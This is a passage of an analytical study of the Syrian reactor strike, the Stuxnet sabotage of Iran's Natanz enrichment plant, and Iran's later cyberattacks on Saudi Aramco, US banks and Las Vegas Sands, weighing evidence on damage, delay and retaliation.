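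Assad's behavior fits the theory, but his denial was seriously incomplete. He told the BBC that Israel had bombed a Syrian military building, which is reason enough to retaliate whether or not it held a reactor. Few Syrians took the story seriously, which helped him more than the denial did. Andrew Tabler, an analyst who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that people there believed the government and did not think Israel had done it.

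The United States' release of its photographs and a video in April 2008 was a better test of the theory, because Assad could no longer count on his enemies' silence. He still did not retaliate. This weakens the theory but does not refute it, since seven months had passed since the bombing and American officials had waited until they thought the danger was lower. On August 1, 2008, snipers killed General Mohammed Suleiman, the aide who reportedly ran the reactor project, at his weekend home on the coast. Again, Israel did not claim the attack and Syria did not retaliate.

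Syria's military weakness could account for the same restraint. Israeli jamming blinded its air defenses during the raid, and the Israelis say Syria launched no missiles at their planes. Assad had also stayed out of the 2006 war between Israel and his Lebanese ally Hezbollah. Israeli officials cited this as a sign that he would accept a way out of retaliating in 2007, but it is at least as good a sign that he would have avoided a war without one. Still, Syria had Scud missiles, and both Barak and Rice feared a wider war. Weakness better explains why Assad did not start a war than why he did not fire even a token shot.

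Later Israeli practice also suggests that silence was not essential. By January 2019 Israel was announcing some of its strikes in Syria as they happened (Wermenbol 2019), and Assad did not go to war in response. But he had been fighting a civil war for eight years by then, so his restraint in 2019 is a poor guide to his choices in 2007.

The illegality of the reactor better explains Syria's diplomacy. Iraq could take the bombing of Osirak to the Security Council because that reactor was under safeguards. A Syrian complaint would have drawn inspectors to the site, and other governments' reaction to the raid was muted anyway. The reactor's illegality gave Assad a reason to deny that the building had been a reactor, and Israel's silence made the denial easier to sustain.

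Assad may also have wanted peace talks with Israel. In April 2007 Turkey's prime minister reported that Assad was willing to hold them in secret, and indirect talks began in February 2008, five months after the raid. According to Al Majalla, American diplomats thought these talks might make Syria reluctant to accuse Israel of killing Suleiman. In their cables, they described Syrian leaders as divided over whether to break off the talks if Israel was responsible. Syria withdrew from the talks in December 2008 over Israel's war in Gaza.

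Dependence on foreign builders matters more to whether a state rebuilds than to whether it retaliates. Syria had bought a design that only North Korea still built, and after April 2008 both countries knew that American intelligence was watching. But North Korea had sent a senior delegation to Syria soon after the raid, and American officials believed that North Korean advisers helped assess the damage.

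Without records of what Assad told his advisers, nobody can say how much each of these considerations mattered. He probably did not want a war with Israel under any circumstances, and avoiding one was easy because the reactor was secret and Israel stayed silent about the strike.

### What inspectors found after Assad

The IAEA took samples at the three suspected sites in 2024, while Assad was still in power. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that the agency found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, some consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into oxide. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted inspectors unrestricted access in June 2025. On July 17, 2026, his government wrote to the IAEA about another site, which Syria had never declared.

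Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material there, Grossi told reporters (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), 55 tons of it were in fuel rods, and Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. In late August, excavation at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

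These discoveries fill two of the gaps that had kept American confidence low in 2008, when nobody knew where the fuel would come from or where Syria meant to extract the plutonium. The IAEA has now linked one of the three suspected sites to "planned reprocessing activities," according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). A weapons program is by far the most likely explanation, because the reactor supplied no electricity and there was a plan to separate its plutonium. Grossi was more careful, and said that intentions "cannot be judged."

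Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to Site 99, a store of material from the reactor project, according to Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026). Israeli officials said they had threatened to bomb it again if the material stayed there, though an American official said Israel was never on the verge of doing so. The United States then brokered an agreement to remove the material. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports, however, that Syria's foreign minister said in August that the uranium would remain in Syrian custody under IAEA supervision. On September 9 the agency's board declared, with no state objecting, that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Reuters, 2026).

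### Whether Syria tried again

No public evidence shows that Syria began a second reactor before its civil war started in March 2011. After the raid, its atomic energy commission canceled the remaining deliveries of barite, a mineral that improves radiation shielding in concrete. According to Axios, the program's surviving research and storage sites were mostly inactive. The most persistent suspicion concerned an underground site at Qusayr. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Syria* lists a March 2018 report that called the public evidence inconclusive and an October 2024 report on the site's destruction.

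The fuel rods are harder to interpret. Assad kept 55 tons of fuel for a reactor that no longer existed. He may have been saving it for another reactor, as a nuclear hedge, or he may have been unable to get rid of it without exposing the program. The IAEA has not established when Syria made the rods. If Syria made any after the September 2007 bombing, part of the program continued after the reactor was destroyed.

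The lack of evidence from those years does not rule out a second reactor project. American intelligence did not notice the first reactor building until four or five years after construction began, and could not identify it until the spring of 2007, so a second project begun in 2008 could have stayed hidden until the war. CIA analysts also missed Iraq's weapons program two years after the Osirak bombing. Inspectors in Syria provide better evidence against a second reactor. They have had free access since 2025, with the help of a government that has no reason to protect Assad, and have not reported one.

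The war makes it impossible to know what Assad would have done with another ten years of peace and money. It may also have scattered the evidence. Investigators have not recovered the program's technical records or established who ran it after Suleiman's death, and someone may have moved the uranium during the fighting. Britain's representative told the IAEA board in September 2026 that the origin of the material still needed explaining (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*).

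### Why Syria gave way

Even with those gaps, Syria is the clearest case of a target backing down. It lost its reactor, and nobody has found evidence that it tried to replace it or attacked Israel in return. Syria backed down quietly, keeping its uranium and admitting nothing.

In a 2011 brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer wrote that an attack might end a young nuclear program, partly because suppliers may be unwilling to sell to the state again. Syria looked like such a program at the time, but its fuel plant and reprocessing plan put it further along than she could have known, closer to the middle group for which she expected mixed results. Syria therefore supports her hypothesis less than it once seemed to, which leaves more to be explained by the country's particular circumstances.

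Several features of the Syrian case were unusual. The program depended on one building above ground, which Israel could destroy in a night without spreading radiation. Officials had divided the work so that even the specialists at the site knew only their own part, which left few people with a stake in rebuilding it and no public pride to satisfy. The man thought to be in charge died within a year of the bombing, and civil war broke out within four years. Iran's program was much less secret. As Makovsky noted in 2012, governments had been openly debating whether to bomb it, and one of its key sites was deep underground near Qom.

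## Stuxnet and the recovery of Iranian enrichment, 2007 to 2012

Stuxnet was malware that broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while the plant's instruments kept showing normal readings. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that it came from an American operation called Olympic Games, in which Israel took part. Neither government has admitted this, though most researchers treat it as settled. Iraq and Syria knew at once that they had been bombed, but Iran spent months replacing broken machines and seems to have treated the losses as an engineering failure until a Belarusian security company found the malware in June 2010.

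### Counting the broken machines

The best evidence of the damage comes from IAEA inspectors, who had been monitoring the plant since it began operating in February 2007. All of its centrifuges were IR-1s, Iran's first-generation model, arranged in cascades of 164, with 18 cascades to a unit. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the inspectors' quarterly reports to follow the worst-affected unit, A26. Iran was feeding uranium into 12 of its 18 cascades in June 2009, 10 in August and 6 in November. The IAEA's February 2010 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, recorded that Iran had disconnected centrifuges in about 11 cascades, all but one of those still idle.

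Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that the inspectors' cameras recorded some of this, showing workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment and then hundreds of new machines arriving.

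Some of those machines would have broken anyway. The IR-1 is a copy of a Pakistani centrifuge based on a Dutch design that also broke often. Officials close to the IAEA said up to 10 percent could fail in a year. At that rate, a plant of 8,692 machines would lose about 870 a year without sabotage. Iran lost more than that in a few months, and most of the visible trouble was in one unit of 2,952 machines, which would ordinarily lose fewer than 300 in a year.

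A bad batch of centrifuges could have produced the same pattern. Albright and colleagues thought this less likely, because A26 was the second unit Iran had installed and the first had run fairly well. Faulty parts also would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. But in December 2010 Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack, and they called the malware a "reasonable explanation" for the damage. By October 2011 they were treating it as the cause.

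The unit recovered slowly. On August 28, 2010, the IAEA (2010) found 12 of the unit's cascades still idle. Across the plant, the number of centrifuges fed with uranium fell from about 5,000 in the spring of 2009 to 3,772 in January 2010, and it was no higher that August.

### Why output rose

The Natanz plant's output of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent rose by more than a third when the centrifuges broke. The figures below come from three reports by the same institute: Albright and Walrond (2010), *Supplement to Iran’s Gas Centrifuge Program*; Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*; and Albright and Walrond (2011), *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*. The weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes through the centrifuges, which is about two-thirds uranium.

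| Period | Centrifuges being fed, end of period | Output per month | SWU per centrifuge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2009 | 3,936 | 86 kg | 0.64 |
| November 2009–January 2010 | 3,772 | 117 kg | 0.92 |
| February–early August 2010 | 3,772 | 116–120 kg | about 0.9 |
| August–October 2010 | 4,816 | 133 kg | 0.78 |
| The year to autumn 2011 | about 5,860 | about 150 kg | 0.74 by August |

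Fewer centrifuges were producing more because each was doing nearly 50 percent more work. Albright and Walrond suggest that the centrifuges still running had always been the better ones, since most belonged to the older unit, which was in better condition. Average output per centrifuge fell once Iran brought the damaged unit back. The plant also used feed less efficiently. It needed about 10 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product in early 2010, and 13 in 2011. Age and poor manufacturing may account for part of this decline, as may Stuxnet, if it strained machines without breaking them at the time.

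The baseline before the attack is also uncertain. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an earlier version of the malware was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first unit. Output per centrifuge in 2008 and 2009 was poor, mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 SWU a year. That may be normal for a new plant, but it may also reflect undetected sabotage. If sabotage was the cause, part of the rise in 2010 was a recovery from that damage, and comparing 2010 with 2009 understates the attack's effect.

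### What a thousand centrifuges were worth

The loss can be expressed as a share of a bomb. Suppose that Iran lost 1,000 IR-1s for a full year, and that each would have performed 0.9 SWU, the rate of early 2010:

1,000 × 0.9 = 900 SWU.

Carlson estimates that making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes 5,370 SWU, so the loss of 900 SWU was about 17 percent of the work for one bomb. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones 2011) assumes that a bomb needs only 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and that 3,772 centrifuges could make this in a year. That implies about 3,360 SWU per bomb, which raises the share to 27 percent. If the missing machines would have produced only 0.6 SWU each, as many did in 2009, the shares fall to 11 and 18 percent.

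In early 2010 the rest of the plant was producing about 3,400 SWU a year, so it could make up 900 SWU in a little over three months.

The example assumes that Iran could build unlimited replacements. According to experts close to the IAEA, it could not do so by 2011, because sanctions had left it short of the special steel needed for one of the IR-1's parts. Replacing a broken centrifuge then used up some of a limited supply of steel.

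The example also leaves out machines that Iran had installed but was not using. In August 2010 a third unit, A28, had all 18 of its cascades in place but none running. If Stuxnet was the reason, the attack was idling a total of 30 cascades, or 4,920 centrifuges. In a year, they would have produced about 4,430 SWU, 82 percent of Carlson's figure for a bomb. But Iran may have had other reasons to wait. Albright and Walrond thought it might be dealing with technical problems or giving priority to Fordow, the enrichment plant it was building under a mountain near Qom.

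None of this affected the uranium Iran had already enriched. By the end of January 2010 it had produced 2,065 kilograms of low-enriched hexafluoride, enough for one or two bombs if it enriched the material further.

### Blaming the engineers

The attackers wanted Iran to misread the failures. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) quotes a participant in the operation as saying that "the failures should make them feel they were stupid." According to the paper, Iranian officials did not know whether the cause was poor engineering, bad parts or sabotage. They shut down large blocks of centrifuges, blamed one another and fired scientists. In January 2010 the technicians replacing the centrifuges were apparently as puzzled as the inspectors watching them, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, an extract from Kim Zetter's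 book *Countdown to Zero Day*.

Vićić and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of how such confusion might help an attacker. In the model, continuing a project exposes a government to harms such as sanctions, so it continues only if it thinks success is likely enough. Hidden sabotage makes the project look less promising than it is, and the government may abandon it without learning that it was attacked. This works only while the target does not expect sabotage. A government that expects it will blame some of its failures on an enemy and rate its own engineers more highly. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing from further sabotage but has to keep it up, because stopping would make the target even more confident.

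Iran's leaders may have lost faith in some of their scientists, but they kept asking more of the program. Late in 2009, as the centrifuges were failing, the government announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. The announcement may have been bluster, but on February 9, 2010, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in a pilot plant at Natanz, saying that it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. By mid-September it had made 25 kilograms of this material, again measured as hexafluoride.

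These dates also weaken any claim that Stuxnet provoked Iran into speeding up. Iran's largest step toward weapon-grade uranium in those years was enrichment to 20 percent, which began four months before anyone had identified the malware.

### What Iran changed after the discovery

After security companies published their findings, Iran could treat the problem as an attack. Morton writes in *Stuxnet, Flame, and Duqu* that in August 2010 Iran cut infected computers off from the servers that controlled the malware. On November 16 inspectors found that no cascade at Natanz was being fed uranium, but about a week later 28 were running again. Iran did not explain the stoppage. Albright and colleagues wondered whether new damage had caused it or Iran had stopped the cascades to clean the plant's computers.

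The Passive Defense Organization, which protects Iranian infrastructure from attack, was largely responsible for cyber defense. A timeline by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) records that Iran's cyber defense agency reported a second virus, called Stars, in April 2011. Gholam Reza Jalali, the head of the Passive Defense Organization, said it had done "minor damage." That November, Iran announced that it had contained a third virus, Duqu. In March 2012 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace above the existing agencies. Its job included controlling what Iranians could do online, so Stuxnet was at most one reason for creating it.

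In May 2012 Iran disclosed that a fourth program, Flame, had been stealing data from government computers. According to Morton, Flame had operated for more than two years before anyone found it, so the search for Stuxnet had missed it.

Iran also moved toward better centrifuges, though it had started before the attack came to light. At the beginning of 2010 it was testing small groups of two newer models, the IR-2m and IR-4, and by early 2011 it planned a full cascade of each. Albright and Walrond attribute the change to the IR-1's long record of poor performance. Stuxnet can only have made that record worse. By its own account, Iran had also chosen the underground Fordow site in the second half of 2007, well before the heavy losses at Natanz. In late 2010, after foreign governments had exposed the site, Iran cut the number of production cascades planned there from 16 to 12 and set aside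 the rest of the space for testing.

### The dispute over the delay

American officials estimated that Olympic Games had delayed Iran by a year and a half to two years. Some public claims were higher. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011), in *Stuxnet virus sets back Iran's clock*, reported that Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, and Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, believed Iran's efforts had been set back by several years, though they were not speaking only of the malware. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more.

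Jones thought the idea was a delusion. He pointed out in March 2011 that Iran was producing enriched uranium 60 percent faster than in 2009, and calculated that it could turn its stock into enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in a little over two months.

Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, made the fullest case against a delay. Her 2013 paper, *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may have benefited Iran overall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she reasoned that the attack made Iran protect its plants more carefully, which made further cyberattacks harder, and that it persuaded other countries that the program was in trouble, "leaving Iran to progress quietly." The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a milder conclusion,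 quoted in a Cato Institute commentary, that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself."

Barzashka and Jones are right that output never fell, but it was growing, and the attack may have kept it from growing faster, as Barzashka concedes. If the 5,000 centrifuges in use in the spring of 2009 had all kept running, and had worked as well as the 3,772 still in use in January 2010, monthly output that winter would have been about 155 kilograms instead of 117. The plant did not average 150 kilograms a month until the year that ended in autumn 2011, so by this rough calculation its rate of production was about a year behind.

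Iran's uranium stockpile was set back much less. A shortfall of some 35 kilograms a month for about a year comes to roughly 400 kilograms, which Iran could produce in under three months at the 2011 rate. Both figures are probably too high, because the machines that failed seem to have been worse than the ones that survived. They would be too low if the earlier version of Stuxnet had been holding the plant back since 2007, or if Iran would otherwise have started up its third unit. American officials estimated a longer delay, of a year and a half to two years, which depends on at least one of those assumptions. They did not publish their reasoning.

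The claim that Iran came out ahead is harder to support. Iran improved its defenses, and the saboteurs who struck Natanz in 2020 and 2021 reportedly used explosives, which fits Barzashka's point that cyberattacks became more difficult. But the United States and the European Union did not leave Iran to progress quietly. In 2012 they imposed much harsher sanctions, including a European embargo on Iranian oil.

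Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium kept growing despite Stuxnet. According to the Cato Institute's commentary, the stockpile rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. Lindsay has since come to think that studying Stuxnet alone is a mistake. In a summary published by the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, he describes Stuxnet as part of a set of covert campaigns that ran for two decades. A delay of a few months matters more if the attacker can cause another one each year, but Iran's stockpile grew nearly tenfold during such a campaign.

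### Why retaliation had to wait

Iran could not retaliate for Stuxnet until it knew it had been attacked. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said on November 23, 2010, that "Westerners" had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, and that his staff had caught it before it did any harm. The crates of broken centrifuges make it hard to believe that they caught it in time, and the dismissals suggest that Iran did not know the cause while the damage was happening.

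After the summer of 2010, Iran knew that someone had written malware to damage its equipment, but it still could not prove who, and it was unclear how many of the breakages the malware had caused. Retaliation would have looked to other governments like an unprovoked attack, and Iran would have had to justify it by revealing how badly its plant had been damaged. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad played down the damage, saying on November 29 that unnamed enemies had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges." Like Assad's story about an empty military building, this made the damage seem too small to require a response.

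Uncertainty about who was behind Stuxnet explains Iran's lack of visible retaliation less well after November 2010. By then Iranian officials were publicly blaming the West, a year and a half before the New York Times described Olympic Games. Iran may have lacked the means to respond in kind, since a state needs time to train or recruit capable hackers. Its hackers' best-known attacks, on the oil company Saudi Aramco and on American banks, came in 2012 and after. Iran also had newer grievances. On the day Ahmadinejad spoke, bombers in Tehran killed one nuclear scientist and wounded another, so later Iranian retaliation could have been for the killings, the sanctions or the malware.

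## Iranian cyberattacks on Saudi Aramco and US banks, 2012 to 2014

In August 2012 malware erased the data on some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Other attacks blocked the websites of American banks, on and off, from late 2011 to mid-2013, and in February 2014 hackers wiped servers at the casino company Las Vegas Sands. American officials blamed Iran for all of them, but Iran has generally denied such charges. Direct evidence of a motive connected with the nuclear program exists only for the bank attacks, and that evidence does not mention Stuxnet by name. People nonetheless often describe the attacks as Iran's delayed revenge for Stuxnet.

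### Saudi Aramco and RasGas

At 11:08 a.m. on August 15, 2012, someone with privileged access to Aramco's network released the malware that became known as Shamoon. Most of the staff had stayed home to prepare for a Muslim holy night. Shamoon erased the files on three-quarters of the company's office PCs and left an image of a burning American flag in their place, according to *Details of cyber attack against Saudi energy giant* (Perlroth, 2012). US defense secretary Leon Panetta said in a speech that Aramco had to replace more than 30,000 computers (*Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, 2012), but Perlroth's sources said that it replaced the hard drives, a much cheaper repair. Less than two weeks later, an attack knocked the Qatari gas company RasGas offline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*.

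Oil production continued because Aramco ran it on a separate network. Datamation reported Aramco's announcement that its 30,000 PCs were back online, but The Washington Times (2012) found one of the company's websites still down on August 27. In *Iran's Cyber Threat*, a history of Iranian hacking, Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018) estimate the cost only loosely, at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

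A previously unknown group, the Cutting Sword of Justice, claimed the Aramco attack in an online post. Prince (2012), in *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company*, reported that the date and time coded into Shamoon matched those in the post. The match ties the malware to Aramco but does not show who wrote the malware. The Saudi inquiry blamed organized hackers from several foreign countries, according to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012).

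American officials blamed Iran within weeks, but Perlroth noted that they offered no specific evidence. One former official told reporters that the resources needed for the attack pointed to a state, according to MPR News' *Iran hackers behind Gulf oil cyberattacks, U.S. says* (2012). That argument is weak, because Anderson and Sadjadpour describe the operation as technically simple, requiring the attackers to compromise only a few of Aramco's IT staff. A top-secret memo from April 2013 is better evidence. In it, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, attributed the attack to Iran without qualification, and they did not expect the public to read it.

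### The banks

The hackers who attacked the banks took control of thousands of computers elsewhere and used them to send so much traffic to the banks' websites that customers could not get through. This was a distributed denial-of-service attack, and the hackers did not break into the banks themselves.

The most detailed account comes from a March 2016 indictment, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*. Prosecutors alleged that the attacks began in about December 2011 and were sporadic until September 2012, then came almost weekly until about May 2013, usually between Tuesday and Thursday during business hours. In all, they hit 46 companies on more than 176 days. Traffic peaked at 140 gigabits per second, which Anderson and Sadjadpour say was three times what the banks could handle. Hundreds of thousands of customers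 lost online access to their accounts, but the attackers took no customer data. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars on repairs.

The indictment alleges that the defendants worked for two Iranian companies sponsored by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that one defendant received credit toward his compulsory military service for his hacking. Prosecutors have not had to prove any of this at trial. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the United States had offered no documentary evidence and was in no position to accuse anyone, according to USIP's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*.

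### Las Vegas Sands

In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the chief executive and largest shareholder of Las Vegas Sands, said at a public event that the United States should use a nuclear weapon against Iran. Iranian hackers attacked the company on February 10, 2014. Nextgov's *Sands Casino Corporate Systems Eviscerated by Iranians* (2014) reported that they wiped about three-quarters of the company's servers in Las Vegas, and that recovery could cost more than $40 million. The hotels and casinos stayed open because the hackers never reached a key mainframe.

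The motive for this attack is clearer than for the others. The hackers put images condemning Adelson on the casino's websites, according to Business Insider's *That Time Iranian Hackers Paralyzed Billionaire Sheldon Adelson's Las Vegas Casino*. Reuters' *Las Vegas Sands' network hit by destructive malware in Feb* (2014) reported that the company's investigators blamed hacker activists who wanted to punish Adelson for his remark. A year later, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, called it an Iranian attack and the first destructive cyberattack by a state on American soil (*Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing*, 2015). Both accounts could be true, because Iran's security services do much of their hacking through small groups of contractors and amateurs.

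### What Iran was answering

By the time of the Aramco attack, Iran had several grievances besides Stuxnet.

| Date | Possible provocation | Attack attributed to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Discovery of Stuxnet | |
| November 2011 | New US sanctions on Iranian oil and finance | |
| December 2011 | | First attacks on US banks |
| Late April 2012 | Wiper malware hits Iran's oil ministry | |
| June 2012 | New York Times describes Olympic Games | |
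| August 2012 | | Saudi Aramco and RasGas |
| September 2012 to May 2013 | | Almost weekly attacks on US banks |
| October 2013 | Adelson's remark | |
| February 2014 | | Las Vegas Sands |

Wiper is the closest match to the Aramco attack. It overwrote hard drives at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company, and less than four months later Shamoon did the same at Saudi Aramco, the oil company of an American ally. Kaspersky, the Russian security firm that investigated Wiper, found traces of it on damaged disks but never recovered a copy. In *What was that Wiper thing?*, Kaspersky wrote that file names hinted at a link to Stuxnet, though it could not be sure of one, and that Shamoon was a possible copycat. Anderson and Sadjadpour attribute Wiper to Israel based only on press reports.

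The main evidence of motive is the NSA memo *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, prepared for the agency's director before a meeting with GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence service. The Intercept (2015) published it from the files leaked by Edward Snowden. NSA analysts wrote that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks to be retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector," and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. Of Aramco, they wrote only that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry that April and had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others." Because a state can copy a method without seeking revenge, the memo is evidence that Wiper gave Iran the idea for Shamoon, but not that Iran was avenging Wiper.

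The phrase "Western activities" is also vague. It might cover Stuxnet, the killing of scientists or even sanctions, and the memo does not reproduce the intercepts. The dates suggest that sanctions mattered. If the indictment is right, the first bank attacks came a month after the United States tightened its restrictions on Iranian finance and at least four months before the damage at the oil ministry. NSA analysts dated the start of the campaign to August 2012, after both events, but they may have counted only the larger waves of attacks.

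Sanctions may also explain the attack on Aramco. Carr (2012), in *Ridiculous Administration Premise on U.S., Iran, and Saudi Aramco*, argued that Iran was warning Saudi Arabia not to raise its oil output while sanctions kept Iranian oil off the market. He concluded that no country that believed the United States had attacked it would take revenge on a different country. This goes too far, since Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991 while American aircraft were bombing Iraq. Still, his explanation accounts for the choice of an oil company, and Iran had its own reasons to hurt Saudi Arabia, a rival.

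The attackers said they were protesting Saudi support for "oppressive measures" in Syria, Bahrain, Yemen and other countries, and had chosen Aramco because it was the monarchy's largest source of money. This may have been a real motive, since Iran and Saudi Arabia backed opposite sides in several of those conflicts, but it does not explain why the malware overwrote Aramco's files with an image of a burning American flag.

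Others read the attack as a warning. Brookings' *In Saudi Arabia and Israel, Signals That Iran Has Retaliation in Works* argued that Iran was demonstrating how it would respond if the United States or Israel bombed its nuclear sites. In 2012 both American presidential candidates were threatening military action, so Iran had good reason to show what it could do. It could have wanted to send such a warning even if it had not been attacked first.

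Wiper and the sanctions together explain the Aramco attack better than Stuxnet does, because they were more recent and both had hit Iran's oil industry. The intercepts make it likely that the bank attacks were retaliation over the nuclear program, and sanctions were probably part of the grievance. The Sands attack was a response to a speech.

### Delay, soft targets and limited damage

The attack on Aramco came about two years after the discovery of Stuxnet. The usual explanation for the delay is that Iran had to build a force first, but this is weakened by how few people the attacks needed. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that Iranian hacking teams had at most ten people, and that a few young computer experts were enough to overwhelm the banks. Iran's military did create a "cybercorps" in 2011, partly in response to the attacks on Natanz, according to the New York Times story *Iran’s Hand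 Is Suspected in Computer Attacks* (2012).

The delay is also much shorter if Iran was responding to something other than Stuxnet. Kaspersky's researchers traced the wiping of one Iranian computer to April 22, 2012, 115 days before the Aramco attack. Adelson's remark came 110 days before the attack on his company. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but both gaps are consistent with the time a small team would need to pick a target, find a way in and prepare its malware. If Iran could do this in about four months, lack of skill may not explain a two-year wait, at least once its cybercorps existed, and Iran may never have intended a separate reply to Stuxnet.

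All of the victims were businesses with weaker defenses than a government's. Anderson and Sadjadpour argue that Iran attacks American allies when it cannot do much harm to the United States. They suggest that Iran has been more careful with Israel, which has better defenses and might retaliate. If they are right, Iran is most likely to retaliate against countries that cannot easily hit back, whether or not those countries had any part in the original attack.

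The damage was expensive but repairable. Stuxnet had physically broken centrifuges, whereas Aramco and Sands could install new drives and servers, and the banks' websites recovered when the traffic stopped. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, thinks Iran deliberately made the attacks damaging enough to notice but not serious enough to start a larger conflict. The limited damage fits this view, but neither the Aramco nor the Sands attack shows that Iran held back from worse damage it could have done. Aramco's oil kept flowing because of how the company had arranged its networks, and Sands' casinos stayed open because the hackers failed to reach the mainframe.

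According to the indictment, one of the bank hackers repeatedly entered the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, in August and September 2013. His access would normally have let him operate the dam's sluice gate, but workers had disconnected it for maintenance. Prosecutors accused him of collecting information about the dam but did not allege that he tried to move the gate.

### The lull

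The NSA predicted in its memo that the bank attacks would continue, because Iran considered them a success. Going by the dates in the indictment, they stopped a few weeks later, in about May 2013, though Anderson and Sadjadpour mention one more attempt that July, which had little visible effect. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013 on a promise to settle the nuclear dispute, and an interim agreement followed in November.

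Diplomacy is only part of the explanation. The banks had steadily improved their defenses, so each wave achieved less than the one before. The Sands attack also came less than three months after the interim agreement. Anderson and Sadjadpour date the real decline in disruptive attacks between Iran and the United States to the full nuclear deal of July 2015. Iranian hackers kept spying throughout and tried to break into the American negotiators' private email accounts.

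The nuclear deal did not settle Iran's quarrels with Saudi Arabia. From November 2016 to January 2017, an updated version of Shamoon, with references to the war in Yemen in its code, destroyed files at Saudi ministries and companies. Iran therefore still had the means and the willingness to attack, which makes it more likely that the lull in its attacks on the United States was a political choice.

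### How often cyberattacks draw a response

Iran's behavior in 2012 was probably unusual. *The Cybersecurity Threat* (Clapper, 2015), the published assessment of the American intelligence agencies, said that most victims of cyberattacks had responded mutedly, which made low-level attacks a fairly safe means of coercion short of war. It said the time needed to identify an attacker added to this safety, since the moment for a response may have passed by then. This is a judgment by intelligence officials and not a count, and any count would miss covert responses because it would have to rely on the public record.

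Panetta warned in October 2012 that the United States could find and punish its attackers, but he did not say that Iran had attacked Aramco. American prosecutors charged the bank hackers almost three years after the attacks had stopped. The banks responded mostly by spending more on security. According to Clapper's assessment, JPMorgan Chase planned to spend $250 million a year on security by the end of 2014, more than the banks' reported repair costs for the entire campaign.

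In late 2012 Iran reported new attacks on its central bank and on the computers of its offshore drilling platforms. These may have been a covert reply to Shamoon or a continuation of the earlier campaign against Iran; it is not publicly known which. Even if they were a reply, neither side escalated from cyberattacks to military strikes. The American assessment describes Iran's approach as "asymmetric but proportional retaliation." That seems fair for the attacks on Aramco and the banks, but it is a poor description of the Sands attack, in which Iran destroyed a company's servers because of something its owner had said.

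### Whether Iran would have built these forces anyway

Even if Iran's 2012 attacks were retaliation, one can doubt that foreign sabotage gave it the means to carry them out. According to The Cipher Brief, a security publication, Iranian officials began to stress cyber warfare in their military doctrine in the mid-2000s, and Anderson and Sadjadpour date the first campaigns by state-aligned hackers to about 2007. These hackers' early targets were mainly Iranians. During the mass protests that followed the disputed election of June 2009, hackers loyal to the government spied on activists, attacked opposition websites and took Twitter offline for several hours. Some of the malware later used to destroy data in Saudi Arabia was first used to spy on those protesters. On this view, Iran would have built much the same force without Stuxnet because it feared its own citizens.

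Other specialists disagree. A separate Cipher Brief article cites experts who say that Iran pursued cyber capabilities without much urgency until Stuxnet came to light. The creation of the cybercorps the following year supports their view. Eisenstadt calls Stuxnet a "second shock" to Iranian cyber policy, which suggests that the attack sped up an effort already under way.

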